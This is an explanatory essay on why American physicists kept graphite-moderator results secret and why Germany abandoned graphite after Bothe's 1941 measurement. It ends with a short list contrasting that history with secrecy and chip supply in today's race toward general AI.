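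In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption more accurately, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project. By June, American physicists had concluded that graphite and uranium offered the easiest route to a chain reaction. Szilard had wanted to keep such results secret since 1939, while Fermi disliked censorship. In February 1940, Szilard had sent *Physical Review* a paper on a graphite reactor, partly to press the government for support, and officials asked him to delay publication. The physicists also kept their graphite measurements out of the journals. The editors of *Physical Review* later withheld other papers because they feared that German scientists would use them to build a bomb (APS News, 2024).

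German physicists therefore had to rely on their own measurements. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in several countries, reports that Bothe found a diffusion length of about 35 centimetres; the correct value was about 50. The diffusion length measures how far a slowed neutron gets before something absorbs it. Other things being equal, absorption is inversely proportional to the square of this length, so the graphite seemed to absorb about twice as many neutrons as pure carbon would ((50/35)² ≈ 2). Bothe concluded that it would not work as a moderator.

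In the same month, the American chemist Clement Rodden was already preparing to remove boron from a block of graphite Szilard had sent. Rodden (1941) told Szilard that he had considered using chlorine but would first try burning a sample to ash. The Americans treated neutron absorption by graphite as an impurity problem they could solve.

Germany gave up graphite as a moderator and depended on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Fermi's team used graphite to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The last German reactor, in April 1945, contained 1,400 litres of heavy water and 664 cubes of uranium. It would have needed at least 3,390 litres and 1,500 cubes to sustain a chain reaction.

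German physicists believed they had already ruled graphite out, so the attacks did not push Germany towards it. If anything, the attacks confirmed that heavy water was worth having. Secrecy reinforced the restriction, because the Germans had no published American result to make them question Bothe's.

Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. In a 1967 interview, Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German programme, blamed the measurement and thought that nitrogen in the air between the graphite blocks had spoiled it. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, compared American and German graphite and found that Fermi and Bothe had both used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's result is reliable as it stands. The difference in material mattered more. American manufacturers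 could make graphite from petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal and contained more boron, so Bothe was right that the graphite available to him was impractical. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* describes the decision to abandon graphite as a rational response to a shortage of suitable material.

Other evidence supports this view. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot also measured too much absorption because his graphite was impure. Germany's leaders gave the project little priority while they seemed to be winning the war, and the last reactor was short of both uranium and heavy water. Even so, German physicists would have learned from Fermi's figures that purer graphite was worth paying for. American secrecy probably kept a useful clue from them, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

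Secrecy could also alert a rival. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in *Physical Review* that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause. No American responded, and the American physicist Herbert York later wrote that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

### What is different about AI

- Fermi and Szilard had good evidence for graphite when they withheld their measurements. Nobody has comparable evidence for an alternative route to general AI, so there may be nothing of equal value to hide.
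- Wartime physicists worked for governments, published little and could not change sides easily. AI researchers often change employers, and their companies announce successes to attract customers and investors.
- Germany depended on heavy water from one country, while Chinese developers get chips from many sources. A chip shortage also hinders language models and world models alike, whereas a shortage of heavy water did nothing to make graphite less available.
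- Bothe's measurement seemed to settle the question. No single experiment can rule out a route to general AI, and Chinese institutes are already working on several, so China's leading companies could be wrong about language models without the whole country making the same mistake.
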